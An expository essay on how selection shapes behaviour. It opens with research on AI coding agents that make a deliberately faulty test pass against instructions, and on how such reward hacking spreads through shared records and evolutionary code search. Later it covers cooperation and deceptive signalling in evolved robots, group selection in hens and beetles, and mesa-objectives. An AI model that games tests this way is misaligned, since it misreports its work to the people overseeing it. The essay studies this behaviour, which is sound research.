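A language model can also pick up an exploit by reading about it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

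When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" if the code had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

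Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. A likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

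The agents imitated cheating they had seen rather than inheriting it. The experiments involved no reproduction, no selection by score, and no change to the models' weights. The habit lasted only while the agent could still see the example it came from. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

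In evolutionary search with language models, an exploit can spread because a new program inherits its parent's code, and because the model writing that program may also read others from the archive (in OpenEvolve, the top three and two chosen for variety). Removing an exploit from the list of parents therefore isn't enough to stop it spreading if the model can still read it. In Vesper, the share of programs rejected as exploits was about twice as high when agents could look up earlier attempts. Vesper didn't store the rejected programs, so agents could have copied only exploits that the reviewer had missed. With two runs per setting, the difference may also be due to chance.

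### Evolution compared with independent sampling

Researchers use these systems despite the risk of a takeover because building on earlier programs is supposed to give better results. Oved and colleagues tested this by comparing three evolutionary methods with independent sampling, in which a language model writes thousands of programs from the task description alone and the researcher keeps the best one.

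Earlier comparisons usually gave evolution and independent generation the same number of programs. This favours evolution, because its prompts also contain the parent program and other material from the archive, and providers charge by the token. In these experiments, an evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent one 4,000 to 6,000. A million tokens therefore produced 26 to 62 evolved programs or 165 to 246 independent ones.

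The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's best score at equal token cost, after the researchers removed exploits. Each range covers the three evolutionary methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Packing circles | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Sending data between cloud servers | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
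| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On the Heilbronn problem, repeatedly improving a good program kept producing gains. Gemini gained much more from evolution, so the value of selection depends on the model as well as the task. Larger budgets might favour evolution, because the comparison ended when the independent samples ran out, while evolution's scores were still rising and sampling's had nearly levelled off.

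Vesper's results suggest that effort per program can matter more than the number of programs. With the same model and token budget (40 million), Vesper's agents wrote about 450 programs, testing and correcting each one as they went, and reached 2.636 on the circle puzzle. OpenEvolve wrote about 1,500, each in a single attempt, and reached 2.541.

Independent sampling can still produce exploits, and the highest-scoring of 8,000 programs may be one. But every sample starts from the task description rather than from an earlier program, so exploits aren't passed on. If the top-scoring program is an exploit, a researcher can discard it and consider the next one, which wasn't derived from it.

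## Selecting for cooperation in robots, hens and beetles

Most of the agents described so far were tested alone, so they had nobody to help or deceive. Agents in groups can do both. Worker ants, for example, raise their queen's young and have none of their own. Help that leaves the helper worse off is a puzzle for any kind of selection, because an agent that gives up points to help others will leave fewer offspring than one that keeps its points and accepts the gifts. The tendency to give should therefore disappear.

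Experiments with robots, poultry and insects show fairly precisely when selection favours cooperation. It depends on how closely group members are related and on whether the breeder scores and copies individuals or whole groups (the level of selection).

### Hamilton's rule

Floreano and Keller distinguish cooperation, which increases the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, from altruism, which helps the recipient but reduces the helper's own fitness. Neither term, in this technical sense, refers to motives.

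In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when an altruistic behaviour should become more common:

$$r\,b > c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for cousins.

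Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that a relative can raise three more. If the relative is a sister, *rb* is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. That exceeds the cost of 1, so genes for this behaviour spread. If the relative is a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375 and the genes die out. Help that goes to random strangers has an *r* of zero, so no benefit is large enough. (Biologists call the total that matters here, which counts effects on relatives in proportion to *r*, inclusive fitness.)

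### Robots that could share their food

Biologists can rarely measure *b* and *c* in animals, so most tests of the rule have been rough, but researchers can set both numbers in experiments with robots.

The Lausanne laboratories of Floreano and Keller began with groups of ten small robots that pushed tokens to a white wall. A robot could push a small token alone and earn one point for itself. A large token needed at least two robots but earned a point for everyone in the group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that when the arena held both kinds, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones together, even though this somewhat lowered their own scores. The difference was in the direction Hamilton's rule predicts, but the results didn't show whether the change happened at the threshold the rule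 predicts.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, looked for the exact threshold. Eight simulated robots, each about the size of a matchbox stood on end, searched an arena half a metre square for eight food items and pushed them to the white wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 weights. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and the third decided whether the robot kept the food it delivered or shared it. A kept item earned the robot *c* points. A shared item earned it nothing and gave the other seven robots *b* points to split equally. A robot's score was therefore

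$$\text{score} = c \times (\text{items it kept}) + \frac{b}{7} \times (\text{items the other seven shared})$$

No robot could raise its own score by sharing.

The researchers controlled relatedness (*r*) by cloning. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one of another, the chance that two randomly chosen members are clones is (7 × 6)/(8 × 7), or 0.75. Groups split 6:1:1 gave about 0.54, groups split 3:3:2 gave 0.25, and groups of eight different robots gave zero. A robot that shares gives *b*/7 points to each of the seven others, and on average 7*r* of those are copies of itself. Its genotype gains *rb* points through them and loses *c*, so sharing is favoured when *rb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule.

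They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Every group had ten one-minute trials per generation, so testing a single population on one set of real robots would have taken nearly two years without a break. The table shows how much of their food the robots shared at the end.

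| Cost ÷ benefit | *r* = 0 | *r* ≈ 0.25 | *r* ≈ 0.5 | *r* ≈ 0.75 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Little | Most | Most | Most | Most |
| 0.25 | Little | About half | Most | Most | Most |
| 0.50 | Little | Little | About half | Most | Most |
| 0.75 | Little | Little | Little | About half | Most |
| 1.00 | Little | Little | Little | Little | About half |

In every row, the switch came where *r* passed *c*/*b*. Where the two were equal, a genotype did equally well whether it shared or not, so selection favoured neither. The average level of sharing stayed near the 50% at which the random networks had started, but individual populations drifted apart, varying more than ten times as much as populations with *r* above or below *c*/*b*. Mutation kept those other populations slightly short of sharing everything or nothing.

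This agreement is impressive because the usual derivation of the rule assumes that genes have small, independent effects, and these genes did not. In two of the treatments, Waibel and colleagues found that more than 40% of medium-sized mutations changed a robot's foraging by over a quarter, and that nearly 60% of mutations had a different effect when another mutation was present. But in the experiment, a shared item was worth the same to its recipients whether or not they shared too. In nature, help is often worth more when others also help, which makes *b* and *c* hard to define and even harder to measure.

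At a ratio of 0.5, a designer could get altruistic robots by changing only how they were grouped. The same scoring formula produced selfish robots in groups split 3:3:2 and generous ones in groups split 7:1. The generous robots shared indiscriminately because they all looked alike and had no memory of past encounters, so they could not tell a clone from a stranger. If moved to a group of strangers, such a robot would keep sharing until selection removed the habit.

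*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* suggests that selection can act against helping when partners are strangers. In its simulations, robots paired with clones evolved to help each other, while robots paired at random became good foragers but helped less often than they would have by accident, so they were actively avoiding it.

### Lights near the food

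The researchers had built food sharing into the network as a single output. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) gave their robots a light but did not specify how to use it.

Ten robots foraged in a three-metre arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Producing the light carried no penalty, but it could attract other robots, and only eight of the ten could fit around the food.

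A colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Under individual selection, the 200 highest-scoring robots out of 1,000 became parents. Under colony selection, every robot in the best 20 of the 100 colonies became a parent. Combining the two colony types with the two selection methods gave four treatments, each repeated 20 times and matched with a control in which the blue lights were disabled.

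| Colony | Selection by | Signals that evolved | Foraging compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Helpful: near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Individual | Helpful, but with weak poison signals | Better |
| Unrelated | Colony | Helpful, but with weak poison signals | Better |
| Unrelated | Individual | Misleading: away from the food | Worse |

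The fitness score had no term for honesty or light signals. Helpful signals still evolved wherever a robot's genes could benefit from another robot finding food. Among clones, the robot that followed a signal carried the same genes as the one that sent it. In colonies of unrelated robots selected as a whole, the sender reproduced only if its colony did well, so a colony-mate's points helped it as much as its own. When robots were unrelated and selected individually, a robot that led others to food was helping its competitors.

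In that last treatment, robots lit up far from the food, and in 17 of 20 runs the others were still attracted to blue light, even though following a false signal wastes time. Floreano and colleagues think the attraction evolved before the false signalling. Early robots flashed at random, and because successful foragers gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, so following it was useful. Once most robots followed the light, flashing elsewhere drew competitors away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if following the light was gradually putting robots at a disadvantage.

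Colonies that evolved helpful signalling could also settle on the worse of two conventions. Clone colonies that marked the food scored about 260 on average, while those that marked the poison scored 197. Under colony selection, none of them switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that began to mark food in a colony where blue meant danger would have driven its colony-mates away from the food, so performance would have had to fall before the colony could reach the better system. The fitness function was deceptive in the same way as the one that trapped Lehman and Stanley's maze robots in dead ends. The few colonies that did switch came from the treatments with weak poison signals, where switching sacrificed less fitness.

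Colony selection also has a drawback. In the controls without lights, unrelated robots selected by colony foraged worst, probably because copying every member of a good colony also copies its poor foragers. Clones have no inherited differences, so colony selection doesn't have this drawback for them, and colonies of clones did best.

### Hiding information without quite succeeding

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked the worst case, which was unrelated robots under individual selection, generation by generation. They first forced the robots to flash at random. Blue light became more concentrated near the food from the third generation on, so a robot could reveal the food's position just by being there. After generation 9, the robots were reliably attracted to blue light.

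Then the researchers let the flashing evolve. They measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure rose to 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell steeply for about 30 generations, as the robots flashed less, especially near the food.

It never reached zero, however. The robots were still slightly attracted to blue light at generation 500. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback in the selection pressure. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so flashing at the food attracted fewer rivals and did less harm to the robot that flashed. Selection against flashing therefore weakened, until new mutations replaced the informative flashes as quickly as selection removed them. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near the food, but 11.2% flashed there more than half the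 time.

To check this, the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its value for the second half of the run. Flashing near the food fell from 12% of the time to 8%. The amount of information hardly changed, because more robots found the food when there were fewer harmful mutations, and the crowd around it revealed its position.

These robots signalled falsely because the variants that happened to do so left more copies, which is also why Ofria's digital organisms "played dead". This explanation doesn't require the robots to have intended to mislead, and their controllers were about as simple as Waibel's. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of animal behaviour research, concludes from the robots that behaviour can function as deception at low levels of complexity. It suggests comparing species by how complex their deception is and how widely they can apply it, since merely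 finding deception reveals little about a mind.

### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeders also have to choose between selecting individuals and selecting groups. Hens kept several to a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Selecting the individual hens that lay the most eggs may not help, because a hen can lay well by driving others from the feed.

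Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported an experiment that began in 1982. Each cage held daughters of one father, and Muir kept or rejected the family as a unit according to how the cage had done. These are the changes over a year of laying:

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
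| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By the sixth generation, the hens died no more often in shared cages than unselected hens did when caged alone (9.1%). Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation. Muir concluded that selection might have made beak-trimming unnecessary.

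Egg output rose by 160%, mainly because the hens lived longer. If they had survived for 348 days but still laid 0.52 eggs a day, each would have produced about 181 eggs. That accounts for about 90 of the 146 extra eggs per hen, and a higher laying rate accounts for the rest.

The breeder's choice of level can be written as a number. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, describe a score that adds a share of the cage-mates' performance to each bird's own:

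$$\text{score}_i = P_i + g \sum_{j \neq i} P_j$$

where *P* is a bird's performance, such as its egg count, and the sum covers the other birds in its cage. When *g* is 0, the score is the bird's own performance. When *g* is 1, every bird in a cage gets the cage's total. Take an invented bully that lays 300 eggs while its three cage-mates manage 100 each, and a peaceful cage where all four hens lay 200. With *g* at 0, the bully scores 300 and a peaceful hen 200, so the bully becomes a parent. With *g* at 1, the scores are 600 and 800. The order reverses when *g* exceeds one third.

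David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who has long defended group selection, tells a more dramatic version of the hen experiment in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*. In his account, Muir also bred from the best layer in each cage, and after six generations had "a nation of psychopaths" whose egg production had collapsed. The published research supports the success of the cage-selected line better than it supports this contrast. Muir (1996) compared that line with an unselected one, and *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages: behavioral responses* (Craig and Muir, 1996) added a commercial strain of different ancestry. The later summary by Muir and colleagues does state that individual selection, starting from the same birds, made survival worse.

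### Quail in family cages

Since the hens in each cage were half-sisters, Muir's success could be due to kinship, to selection by group, or to both. Wilson rejects kinship as the explanation because the birds were siblings under both methods. He argues that family cages helped by concentrating gentle birds in some cages and vicious ones in others, which created large differences between cages for selection to act on.

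Muir and colleagues bred two lines of Japanese quail for weight at 43 days, with 16 birds in each cage. The lines differed only in whether cage-mates were half-siblings or all came from different families. For both lines, the researchers used the same statistical method to estimate what a bird would pass on to its offspring, based on its own weight and its relatives' weights. They counted birds that died as weighing nothing, and most deaths came from fighting, pecking or cannibalism.

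Over 17 rounds of selection, quail in family cages gained 1.30 grams per round, compared with 0.13 in mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. The difference arose because a dead bird counted as zero in its family's record. A quail that killed a cage-mate in a family cage therefore lowered its own chance of breeding, whereas in a mixed cage the zero went to another family. As with Waibel's robots, the breeder changed the outcome by changing how the birds were grouped.

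The researchers deliberately kept the quail under a mixture of individual and group selection. Breeding only from whole families quickly reduces the genetic variation in a flock, which leads to inbreeding and limits what later selection can achieve. From their estimates of the quails' genetics, the researchers calculated that giving the group a fifth of the weight would produce close to the best possible response to selection.

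### Beetles selected for small populations

Group selection made hens gentler, but it does not always favour gentleness. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, kept many small populations of flour beetles and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment the populations with the most adults supplied the founders of the next round, and in another those with the fewest did. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review for livestock breeders, reports that group selection was effective in both directions. In the control populations, individual selection caused a steep decline, from an average of over 200 adults to about 50.

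Adult flour beetles eat eggs and larvae, which strongly affects the size of a population. Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001), in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, describe laboratory strains of a closely related species that differ in their rates of cannibalism. The difference is inherited and had lasted for more than two decades without selection to maintain it. A breeder who selects for small populations is therefore likely to select for cannibalism as well.

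In the 1960s the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding so that the group does not run out of food. Individual selection works against such restraint, because the food that restrained animals leave uneaten feeds the offspring of unrestrained ones. Restraint could evolve only if selection between groups were strong enough to overcome this, which is unlikely in the wild. Wade's experiment imposed such selection artificially, and the beetles responded by eating eggs and larvae. People now retell the result as a cautionary tale about supporters of the theory, who, they say, started from an outcome they found beautiful and looked for a reason why nature would produce it. If the supporters had asked which behaviour would most easily keep a population small, they would have thought of cannibalism long before restraint.

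This is sound advice about fitness functions. The low-population score rewarded having few adults at day 37, and eating eggs reduces the number of adults. For anyone who had wanted restrained breeding, the cannibalism would be an exploit. But Wade wanted to know whether population size would respond to group selection at all, and a response through cannibalism answered that question as well as any other. The tale also leaves out other causes. Wade's tests of the selected beetles traced the differences in population size partly to changes in egg-laying, speed of development and body weight.

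Biologists who work on group selection mostly draw a different lesson from the beetle experiments. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, agrees that Wynne-Edwards's idea was a failure. But he lists 12 laboratory studies of group selection, on beetles, rats, plants, chickens and microbes, and reports that every one found a significant response, generally larger than the classical models predicted.

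He gives two main reasons. The classical models usually shuffled all the survivors together before forming new groups. Wade instead founded each new population from a single old one, so the populations had time to diverge and their members to become related. The models also assumed that each gene adds a fixed amount to a trait, whereas population size depends on how animals affect one another. Goodnight tested this by selecting communities of two beetle species that lived together. The effect of selection on population size vanished when he separated the species, and it did not return when he paired a selected species with an unselected strain of the other. Selection had changed the interaction between those two particular strains, which no individual beetle carries on its own.

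Wilson complains that this evidence has had almost no influence on other evolutionary biologists. According to Muir and colleagues, the doubters' reason is that group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related and rarely move between groups, and failed groups die out completely. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature. But a breeder or a programmer can impose all of these conditions, so the dispute about wild animals has little bearing on whether a designer can select by group.

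The beetle and hen results are also consistent with each other. A hen that killed a cage-mate lowered the number of eggs its cage produced, so selection by cage worked against killing. A beetle that ate an egg lowered the number of adults in its population, which made the population more likely to be selected in the low treatment and less likely in the high one. Group selection favours behaviour that improves the group's score, which may be peaceful or cannibalistic depending on what is scored.

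### Is bred cooperation moral?

Charles Darwin thought that moral people might do no better than immoral ones within a tribe, but that tribes of moral people would have an immense advantage over other tribes, according to Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection*. His argument makes it easy to confuse behaviour that helps a group with behaviour that deserves praise. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* distinguishes the two. Biologists typically call a trait altruistic if it disadvantages the individual, even slightly, regardless of the individual's intentions. Even if such traits were widespread in nature, it would not follow that people ought to behave the same way.

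Waibel's sharing robots were altruists by the biologists' definition, but they were not moral in most ordinary senses of the word. Nothing in their 33 weights represented another robot's needs, and they would have shared food with a robot that had no use for it.

The philosopher Peter Danielson set the bar differently in his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*. He treated a moral agent as one that accepts limits on its own advantage for the sake of others, and asked whether such agents could prosper among selfish ones. His agents were unrelated programs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They could inspect each other's decision rules before they moved. With the usual textbook points, four of the possible rules would score as follows:

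| Player | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only if the other would otherwise defect | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
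| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that can read each other's rules do not need to be related to cooperate, and the constrained ones outscore the defector. But the reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as any rival in every column, partly by exploiting anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Danielson accepted this and still counted it as moral, because it passes up the chance to betray partners whose cooperation depends on its own. Many people would disagree. A fitness function that adds up points can't settle whether such an agent is moral, and it may also hide the exploitation. Once selection has eliminated the unconditional cooperators, conditional and reciprocal cooperators behave identically, so we can't tell from the scores which of them a population contains.

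In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen called this way of building a moral agent "bottom-up", because the designer lets acceptable behaviour emerge through evolution or learning instead of programming an ethical theory into the machine. They saw its appeal, since people also acquire much of their morality before they can state any principle, and written rules tend to conflict or miss cases. But a bottom-up method still needs a criterion of success. Muir's was easy to choose, because hens that die stop laying eggs. For honesty or fairness, choosing the criterion is a large part of the moral problem, and Wallach and Allen expected designers to have to combine evolved or learned behaviour with written principles.

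## What agents selected for reproduction come to want

Selection acts on what agents do, so two agents that behave alike in every trial leave the same number of offspring even if they want different things. Most of the robots described so far don't raise this problem, because nothing in their networks works like a want. But an agent that learns during its life needs some standard for telling good results from bad. If the agent inherits that standard, selection shapes it, and the standard is the closest thing the agent has to a motive.

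### Agents that inherit a sense of good and bad

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each simulated agent had one neural network that chose actions and another that rated the agent's situation. The genotype fixed the rating network for life but set only the starting weights of the action network. An agent became more likely to repeat what it had just done when the rating rose, and less likely when the rating fell. An agent's health and energy, rather than a fitness function, determined whether it reproduced or died.

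In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end more often than populations that did only one. Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far past the original time limit, until it died out. Its members fled from carnivores competently, although their rating networks had become badly adapted to carnivores. *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* (Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues) quotes the explanation that the action network had "shielded" the rating network from selection.

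Shielding can begin when a lineage evolves to rate nearby carnivores as bad, so that each young agent learns to run away. Learning this is dangerous, so mutations that make running innate will spread. Once every agent runs from birth, a mutation that makes carnivores seem pleasant does little harm, since it matters only to the extent that an agent can unlearn running within its lifetime. Anyone watching the population would wrongly conclude that its members dislike carnivores.

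Agents that inherit only their actions avoid this problem but do badly when the effects of those actions change. Damoulas and colleagues simulated agents that had to keep an internal level, such as energy, as high as possible. Some inherited a reward for each change in the level and learned which actions to take. Others inherited the value of each action directly and did not learn. When the effect of every action was reversed in each generation, the learners could still reach perfect scores because their inherited rewards still favoured a higher level. The others' scores were low and erratic, and even when reversals came only every 600 generations, their scores dropped suddenly each time. The comparison somewhat favours the learners, since each had at least 10,000 cycles of practice before its test.

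An inherited standard can work even if it is inaccurate. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) gave their agents less help than Ackley and Littman had, since the agents' inputs did not indicate which features of the world affected fitness. In some of these worlds, agents evolved ratings that were fairly accurate but systematically distorted. The distortions often improved behaviour by making useful features easier to learn or by building in a strategy.

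One of their worlds shows how a false rating can produce good behaviour. It has 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and at each step an agent moves forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 states, returning to 0 after 15. Each state gives −1, 0 or +1 point of fitness, depending on whether its number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by three. A hypothetical agent prefers higher numbers, except for 15, which it likes least. Within five moves it reaches state 14, which gives +1, and stays there. Over a long life it scores almost as well as an agent with perfect ratings, even though it prefers state 12, which gives −1, to state 2, which gives +1.

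### Why a learner should mind being thirsty

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied the same relationship by searching for the inner reward that gave a learning agent the highest fitness. In symbols, they looked for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

where *r* is a reward function, *h* is the history of an agent that learns from those rewards in a randomly drawn environment, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history. The agent never sees *F*. It learns only from *r*.

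In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers with gaps in them. Its life went as follows:

1. The program put food in one corner and water in another, chosen at random, and left them there for the agent's whole life of 75,000 steps.
2. At each step the agent moved, ate or drank. It usually chose the action it currently rated highest, and occasionally one at random.
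3. Eating worked only at the food, and only if the agent wasn't thirsty. It stopped the agent's hunger for one step, which added one point of fitness.
4. Drinking worked only at the water. It added no fitness. Afterwards, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step.
5. The agent received a reward that depended on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and revised its rating of the action it had just taken.

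The rating *Q* of action *a* in state *s* changed by the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + 0.99 \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

where *α* is the speed of learning and *s*′ is the state the agent reached. An action therefore earns a high rating if it brings a reward immediately or leads to a state from which the agent already expects one.

The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. This was the best:

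| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows mattered most. Both rows give the same fitness, but the best reward function penalised the agent an extra 0.04 per step when it was thirsty.

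The penalty for thirst helps because drinking leads to a meal only later, and unreliably. The food and water are at least five moves apart, so an agent that drinks and walks straight to the food has at most a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before thirst returns. If only meals are rewarded, the agent gets no immediate sign that drinking was useful. Each update passes information back by a single step, so the value of a meal has to spread back through every step of the route to the water. With the penalty, the first drink improves the agent's reward at once.

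The size of the penalty also matters, and fitness in the experiment peaked at 0.04 per step. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average, so at that setting it reduces the agent's total penalty by about 0.4, a little less than the 0.51 difference in reward between eating and being hungry. If the penalty were 0.4 per step, a drink would improve the agent's reward about eight times as much as a meal, and the agent would have little reason to leave the water. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

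The search included rewards based only on fitness, so the best reward could not do worse than those. In the experiment, many reward functions did better, and all of these penalised thirst. An outside observer would say that these agents wanted water for its own sake, which fairly describes their reward, although selection had favoured only eating.

### When curiosity is worth more than food

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger gap between reward and fitness in an agent with a worse handicap. The agent searched three dead-end corridors for worms and could see a worm only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent planned with a model of the world that it learned as it went, but the model was built on the assumption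 that everything relevant was in view. It therefore predicted food where the agent had just eaten, in the one corridor where the next worm could not be.

| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found: eating plus novelty | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating typically got stuck after about one worm. The best reward function gave 0.147 for a meal and up to 0.989 for taking an action that the agent had not recently taken in that place. Repeating an action after a gap of 20 steps gave a reward of about 0.94, more than six times the reward for eating. Agents with this reward function ate over 370 times as much as agents rewarded only for eating.

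Novelty seeking here compensates for the agent's lack of memory. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would need about nine steps per worm and could eat roughly 1,100 in a lifetime without any interest in novelty. Singh and colleagues make the more general point that a reward for fitness alone would be enough, given enough time, a stable environment and a learning method sure to find the best behaviour.

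In another experiment, agents had boxes that contained no food for the first half of their lives and always contained food in the second half. The best reward function penalised hunger less while a box was half open. The agents therefore opened boxes even while they were empty, which looks like play, and were ready when the food arrived.

These experiments show which rewards would be worth evolving, but they don't show that evolution finds them. The researchers tried nearly every combination on a list they had written, whereas a lineage that has to improve by small mutations could get stuck on a worse one.

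### Human beings and inclusive fitness

Biologists usually say that natural selection favours inclusive fitness, the quantity behind Hamilton's rule. It counts the offspring an individual would raise without help, plus the extra offspring that its help allows relatives to raise, in proportion to how closely related they are:

$$\text{inclusive fitness}_i = n_i + \sum_j r_{ij}\, b_{ij}$$

Here *n* is the number of offspring individual *i* would raise unaided, *b* is the number that relative *j* gains because of *i*, and *r* is their relatedness. A woman who raises two children unaided and helps her sister raise three extra children has an inclusive fitness of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Those three children don't count towards the sister's own total, which prevents double counting.

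Hardly anyone tries to maximise their inclusive fitness. People want food, sex, status, friendship, love, music and much else. Many want children, but usually far fewer than they could raise, and they use contraception to have sex without conceiving. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children through sperm donation to stop donating. If men wanted inclusive fitness above all, sperm banks would have long waiting lists of donors.

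In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained why creatures selected for reproduction come to want other things. Natural selection can't plan. A taste for sugar spread because our ancestors who liked sweet food tended to leave more descendants, but the taste itself contains no reference to descendants. A desire for inclusive fitness would have been useless to creatures with no idea what a gene was. The single criterion of reproduction therefore produced many separate desires, and Yudkowsky doesn't regret this, since he thinks they include most of what makes life worth living. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he uses the same example to warn that even intense selection on one simple criterion doesn't produce minds that pursue that criterion.

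*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to machine learning in general. It uses "base objective" for the score that training improves. If training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, that goal is the "mesa-objective", and it may be only a proxy for the base objective. The two can agree throughout training and diverge afterwards. The paper argues that proxies should be expected because a simple goal that the agent can observe is easier for selection to find and quicker for the agent to use. A child who stubs a toe can easily notice pain, but lacks the knowledge and computation to work out how the injury affects the spread of its genes.

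### Why selection would supply tastes

Economists had reached a similar conclusion by asking where preferences come from. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Arthur Robson argues that evolution couldn't equip animals with the right response to every situation because they keep meeting choices that their ancestors never faced. The effect of a given amount of food on reproduction is fairly stable over generations, but the chance of finding that food in a particular valley changes. Animals therefore reproduce more successfully if they inherit a value for each outcome and learn the odds.

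Individuals can't learn the values themselves, because one life contains too little information. Suppose that eating a certain fruit raises the expected number of children by 1%, from 2 to 2.02, and that family size varies by chance with a variance of 2. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would require following about 40,000 people who ate the fruit and 40,000 who didn't. But a gene that gives its carriers a taste for the fruit, and therefore a 1% advantage, can spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population in about 900 generations, if chance doesn't eliminate it early on.

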